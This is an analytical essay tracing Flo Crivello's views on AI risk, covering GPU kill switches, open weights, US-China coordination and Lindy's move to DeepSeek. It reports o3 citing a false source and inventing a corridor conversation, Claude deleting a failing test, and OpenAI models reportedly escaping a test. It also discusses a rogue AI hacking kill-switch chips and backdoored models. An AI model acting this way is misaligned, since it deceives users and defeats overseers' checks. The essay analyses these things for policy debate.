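Crivello's preferred policy was a kill switch for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) such as Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers would add a small component to each one so that a central authority could shut them all down at once. Laptops and phones would not have the component. He admitted that these devices would eventually become as powerful as an H100, and claimed only that the switch would give researchers a few more years to work on alignment.

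Labenz asked how it would work, since nobody would want to rely on whoever was on the night shift at each data centre. Crivello suggested a receiver like the GPS chip in a phone, which costs about a dollar and picks up signals from satellites. Ideally the system would also be automatic, as part of Russia's Cold War defences reportedly was. It would detect a rogue superintelligence and turn off the chips running it.

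He raised objections himself. He did not know how anyone would detect such an AI, and it might be too late by the time they did. The AI might also hack the chips or the satellites first. Troynikov's suggestion in March that people could simply cut the power had the same weakness.

Satellite signals are also weak indoors, and the owner of a data centre could block them with metal shielding. One solution is to make chips stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed something like this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In their design, a secure module on the chip would check for a valid operating licence. But any such system gives great power to whoever controls it, including a thief who steals the keys. A false alarm could also shut down hospitals and businesses along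 with the laboratories.

Since then, American politicians have shown more interest in tracking AI chips than in shutting them off. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, mainly to catch smuggling into China. Nvidia opposed kill switches that August, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile states.

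Crivello was furthest from e/acc on the control of AI hardware. Yudkowsky had argued that governments should be prepared to bomb data centres that break an international agreement. Crivello called this the most extreme version of his own proposal but "directionally correct". He thought nobody should be able to accumulate billions of dollars' worth of H100 chips, any more than they could accumulate plutonium.

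### An end to open weights

Crivello also wanted companies to stop releasing the weights of their strongest models, the trained parameters that let anyone run them. He argued that nobody knew what people might build on a published model or could take it back. He thought Meta's Llama 2 was probably harmless, but that if Llama 3 turned out to be as good as GPT-4, it would already be "too late".

The kill switch depends on this rule because the switch covers only data-centre chips and cannot stop a model that people have downloaded and run on other hardware.

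Masad thought such secrecy had already done harm. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared spam and abuse, but there was little of either after the release. He said the company had then set everyone else back three years by keeping GPT-3 closed as well. Grimes replied that harm can take time to appear. About a year after her home address was leaked, someone came to her house to kill her.

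Meta released a model about as capable as GPT-4 in 2024, and no runaway self-improvement or catastrophe had followed by December 2026. Crivello therefore seems to have set the threshold for dangerous models too low. His point that a release cannot be undone still holds, and it matters more for stronger models.

### Could China be persuaded to cooperate?

Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI, and he wanted American companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". In March, Crivello had also used China as an argument against the pause. By November, he thought that people who called coordination impossible understood only basic game theory, and that a few players who dealt with each other repeatedly could coordinate.

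The standard model makes his claim more precise. Suppose that two countries each choose in every round between restraint and racing ahead. Each gets *R* per round if both show restraint and *P* if both race. A country that races alone gets *T* for one round, after which the other races too. If δ is the weight that each country gives to the next round compared with the present one, restraint pays as long as

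δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, which is easy to satisfy. If the first country to build superintelligence gains far more, say *T* = 100, δ must be at least about 0.98. If the winner can prevent any further rounds, the formula no longer applies. Crivello's argument is therefore strong for early agreements, such as sharing test results, but much weaker for the last stage of a race. A country that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence has nothing to gain by winning, so cooperation also depends on whether both governments believe in the danger.

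There were some signs that they might. China took part in the British summit that week, and Labenz mentioned a joint statement in which Chinese and Western academics warned of extinction.

If persuasion failed, Crivello was prepared for the United States to coerce China through chip sales. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government could block sales of its chips to China, as it had done before, or allow only chips with the kill switch inside. This would make voluntary cooperation harder, because a government that suspects a foreign switch in its computers has good reason to build its own chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any.

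## How has he reconciled the concern with running an AI company?

Crivello kept building Lindy throughout. His main justification was that the danger comes from companies that train the most powerful models, while Lindy only writes software around them. He came to view those companies more negatively in 2024, and in 2026 he was calling for a ban on the models Lindy ran on.

### OpenAI's broken promise

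In March 2023, Crivello wanted OpenAI to stay ahead because he trusted Sam Altman. In a May 2024 post, he accused the company of a bait-and-switch on its safety researchers. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, and both its leaders resigned that month.

He was milder in June, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*. He was sure OpenAI had meant to keep its promise, and blamed the failure on the chaos of growing so fast, which he had seen at Uber. He thought the researchers had left because the company let them down, but that it was rational for OpenAI to spend its computing power on stronger models instead.

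Crivello's two accounts of OpenAI's motives conflict. A bait-and-switch is deliberate, whereas in his later account executives who mean well cannot keep a promise under competitive pressure. The later account is the better argument for regulation because it depends much less on whether Altman is a good man. Crivello concluded that the laboratories "can't self regulate" and needed somebody outside to force them.

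He and Labenz had met to discuss *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AGI was near, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that the United States and China would race for it. Aschenbrenner hoped that America could gain enough of a lead to solve the safety problems and then offer China a deal. Crivello now expected takeoff to last one to four years and no longer doubted that AGI would lead to superintelligence.

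He asked for a "Manhattan Project" for alignment, costing tens of billions of dollars. He also suggested making companies spend as much money and computing power on alignment as on training. He expected none of this to pass until AI had caused a disaster on the scale of 9/11.

He still wanted companies to stop publishing model weights, and said that if he were to chain himself to a gate, it would be Meta's. Later in the conversation he said he no longer feared that OpenAI, once his only real supplier, would take all of Lindy's profits, because he could now turn to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama. Llama was an open-weight model, so Lindy was already benefiting from a practice he wanted to end.

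### Is the danger only in the model?

By late 2024 Crivello had rebuilt Lindy. The original version gave the model a long prompt and a set of tools, a design he said was based on an overestimate of what the model could do. In the new version, users could set the order of the steps, so that a customer-support agent always checked the company's records before replying. He described the change in Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, where he also discussed his support for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill in September.

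The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have placed no duties on Lindy. Andreessen, who had helped Crivello's Twitter account grow, blocked him over his views on safety, and Crivello said it hurt. He recalled backing the bill a year and a half earlier, but it was less than a year old when he said this. He may have been thinking of when he began to speak out about AI risk, which would have been around the middle of 2023.

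One of the hosts asked why anyone worried about AI safety would build AI. Crivello replied that he put the chance of doom at about 10%, which left a 90% chance of "pure utopia". He said it would be silly to refuse the upside. He also said the danger was in the underlying models and he struggled to see how Lindy could cause a catastrophe, though he admitted this was a "very self-serving" thing to say.

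The odds he gave cover only doom and utopia. They exclude outcomes in between, such as a disaster that most people survive or a world run by a few AI companies. Excluding these outcomes makes the case for building AI look better than it is.

His distinction between agents and models is partly right. Training gives a model most of its abilities, and a start-up that arranges meetings adds very little to the risk of extinction. But his own technical views weaken the distinction. In November 2023 he argued that GPT-4 was already the core of an AGI and that the rest was engineering outside the model. In June 2024 he said that Lindy's layers of memory, planning and checking made GPT-3 roughly as capable as GPT-4, and GPT-4 roughly as capable as GPT-5. If the software around a model can add a generation of ability, some of the danger must come from that software.

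Lindy also helped pay for the models. Its payments were too small to affect what any laboratory did, but the laboratories rely on money from thousands of such customers to train their next models, so the distinction is a better defense of Crivello's company than of his industry as a whole.

### "The worst-case scenario"

In June 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Living Lindy*, Crivello said the world was "on track for the worst-case scenario". He said DeepSeek was catching up with American laboratories, and he thought China must not win the race. He also said OpenAI's o3 model was lying to him. When he asked it for a source, it cited a paper that did not support its claim, and when he objected, it said it had heard the claim in a corridor at a seminar.

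He also worried about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. He had asked Claude to repair code that was failing a test, and it had deleted the test. Safety researchers had long predicted such behaviour from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and which laboratories were now using much more. Crivello took the success of this prediction as modest evidence for the researchers' other fears.

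He saw some reasons for hope. Researchers were making good progress on interpretability, and the world was calmer than he had expected. He said that if someone had shown him the models of 2025 five years earlier, he would have predicted that "all hell" would break loose. He suspected that it hadn't because people were just slow to exploit new technology.

Lindy's users had not reported any such behaviour. Labenz asked whether the company had its own safeguards or relied on the model to refuse harmful requests. Crivello pointed to a setting that makes an agent ask for confirmation before it acts, and said Lindy trusted its users a lot. That setting is useful against a badly worded email, but much less useful against a model that misleads the person approving its actions.

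### From Claude to DeepSeek

On 3 June 2026 Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4. He said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Lindy's bill from Anthropic had been larger than its payroll for more than two dozen employees. DeepSeek was ten times cheaper and had saved the company millions of dollars. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*, he told CNBC that the switch was "a matter of survival" and that he would go back if Anthropic cut its prices.

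Lindy's own account is a little more modest. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Lindy engineer Škvorc (2026) wrote that the company had moved "most" of its agents' traffic and that costs for that traffic had fallen by about 90%. Customers could still choose Claude. Lindy tested several Chinese models on recorded tasks, rewrote its prompts to suit DeepSeek, and then tried DeepSeek on a small share of users while tracking whether they stayed. An earlier trial of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had gone well in tests but badly in use. One customer said it felt as if their assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

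An American company hosts DeepSeek for Lindy, so customers' emails do not have to go to China. But a year earlier Crivello had named DeepSeek's success as a reason to fear the worst, and Škvorc explained the choice in terms of cost and quality, without mentioning existential risk.

### Four reasons for a ban

Crivello returned to Labenz's podcast in July to launch Lindy Teammate, an AI worker that joins a company's Slack workspace and learns from its conversations. In that episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate* (2026), he said that AGI had arrived, takeoff had begun and nobody had solved alignment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI had just admitted that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another AI company's systems. Crivello called it the most concerning incident so far.

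He also defended a recent post calling for a ban on Chinese models in the United States. OpenAI and Senator Josh Hawley, among others, had proposed similar bans in 2025, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had urged caution.

Crivello's four grounds did not include extinction. He said open-weight models might increase existential risk, but he was undecided and set the question aside. In June 2024 he had wanted companies to stop publishing weights altogether. Lindy had since come to depend on open weights, and the only reasons he gave for valuing them were innovation and the needs of companies like his. Self-interest seems more likely to have influenced him here than in his call for a ban.

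He began by saying that Chinese companies were obviously distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of service and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training from human data. He compared allowing this to letting anyone copy a new medicine, which would make existing drugs cheap but leave people without new ones.

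Labenz replied that American companies had built their models from humanity's writing, including China's, without asking anyone. They also refused to sell Claude to China and lobbied to keep advanced chips from it, so he had some sympathy for the underdog. Crivello answered that everyone can train on public writing, whereas a finished model is one company's expensive work. This is fair, but it supports action against any company that distils, wherever it is based. Crivello preferred a ban partly because he had learned at Uber how hard it was to win against Chinese companies in court.

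In a related accusation, Anthropic later said that DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing their users' prompts to Claude. China's internet regulator was investigating the claim by September, according to *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026).

Crivello's next argument was about censorship. He had asked his own product what happened in Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed protesters in 1989, and it refused to answer. He called Chinese models "the greatest instrument of foreign propaganda on American soil ever". The refusal shows that censorship can survive in a product sold by an American company, but it falls far short of proving his claim about propaganda. He conceded that few of his users ask about such topics.

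He also worried that agents built on Chinese models would let the Chinese Communist Party run parts of the American economy. Labenz pointed out that American companies usually host these models in the United States, so DeepSeek cannot withdraw or alter them. The developers could still have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. Labenz thought interpretability was becoming good enough to keep that risk manageable, while Crivello said nobody yet knew what was inside the models. If Crivello is right, Lindy's customers have reason to worry, because Teammate reads their internal conversations.

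Finally, Crivello wanted to protect American AI companies for national security. Labenz said the companies were doing fine, and Crivello agreed that this was his weakest argument. He added that labs needed revenue to develop better models, and that cheap copies slowed progress by taking that revenue away.

That argument conflicts with his fear of extinction. If takeoff has begun before anyone has solved alignment, slower progress is welcome, and Crivello acknowledged that many of the "doomers" he knew supported open models for this reason. Labenz was tempted to agree with them. Crivello said he did not want China to win the race to ASI, which connects the ban to his old concern about who builds the first one. But an American ASI could be just as deadly if nobody knows how to align it.

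### Insurance or an "FAA for AI"

Labenz suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance instead. A product built on Claude might get a cheaper policy than one built on DeepSeek, whose risks are less well known. Companies could still use Chinese models if they were worth the extra cost.

If a job costs Lindy $50,000 on Claude and DeepSeek is 90% cheaper, the same job costs $5,000 on DeepSeek. Insurance would make Claude the cheaper choice only if insuring DeepSeek cost over $45,000 more than insuring Claude. An insurer might charge that much if it feared a backdoor, but it would have little reason to charge for the risk of propaganda, which harms the public more than the policyholder.

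Crivello said he "would be down" with the idea, but he saw a similar gap. Somebody would have to retrain Chinese models to remove their biases, and no company would pay for it because customers were not asking for it. He suggested an "FAA for AI", after the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It would test retrained models and decide which were fit for use in America. This is milder than a ban because companies could use a Chinese model once somebody had made it safe. In a note announcing the Cognitive Revolution episode, Labenz wrote that he still "definitely [did] not agree" with a ban but thought Crivello was open to compromise.

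Labenz worried mainly about diplomacy. He had just spent two weeks in China, and he thought the United States and China might soon need to agree to slow AI down. He thought a ban would hurt China less than the chip controls did, but it would add to the distrust, and other countries were unlikely to follow it. Crivello answered that governments make deals when it suits them, even with enemies, but Labenz feared that pride might prevent one.

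### Could Lindy have refused?

Crivello admitted that he was arguing against his own interests. He said he was in a "coordination problem" because his competitors would use Chinese models as long as they were available, so he had to use them too.

There is some evidence for this. Crivello told NPR that every AI founder he knew had switched to Chinese models or was thinking about it, and Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was also moving to them to save money. But Jon Gordner, whose start-up Comment.io was making a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth weeks of fixing its mistakes. On OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many models, DeepSeek's share had doubled since January but was still below 20%. In July Crivello was reconsidering DeepSeek because Teammate needed a stronger model. A company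 could evidently survive without Chinese models, though perhaps not one that sold a cheap assistant and spent more on models than on payroll.

His defence fits his views of 2023 better than it first appears to. His optimism about coordination then was about a few players, whereas thousands of companies build AI applications. Suppose that each company keeps a promise to avoid Chinese models with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* companies keep it is

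*q*^*n*

If *q*, the chance that each company keeps its word, is 99%, five laboratories would all keep theirs about 95% of the time, but a thousand application companies would all do so only about once in 23,000 times. A few cheats might not matter, but each would have lower costs than its honest rivals, which would tempt them to cheat too. A voluntary boycott was therefore unlikely to last, and a law is the usual remedy.

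Such a law would be hard to enforce because, as Crivello argued in 2023, nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government would probably have to target the companies that host the models, which are far fewer than the companies that use them.

Following the present rules while asking for stricter ones that would also bind oneself is not hypocritical. A factory owner can support a pollution law without closing the factory first. The ban Crivello supports would also cost Lindy more than his talk of competitors implies. If leaving Claude cut Lindy's model costs by 90%, returning at the same prices would multiply them by ten. Lindy's American rivals would face the same increase, except Anthropic, which sells a competitor to Teammate that runs on its own models. But supporting a ban costs Crivello nothing until one passes, and Lindy keeps the savings in the meantime.

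He is harder to defend for how quickly he hands work to machines he considers unaligned. In the July episode he said that Lindy's engineers hardly reviewed code changes any more. Agents reviewed them, and the staff were "just reviewing the machine that reviews the PRs" (proposed code changes). No competitor forced him to trust the agents that far, and he could introduce closer human review himself, whereas the ban would need a law.
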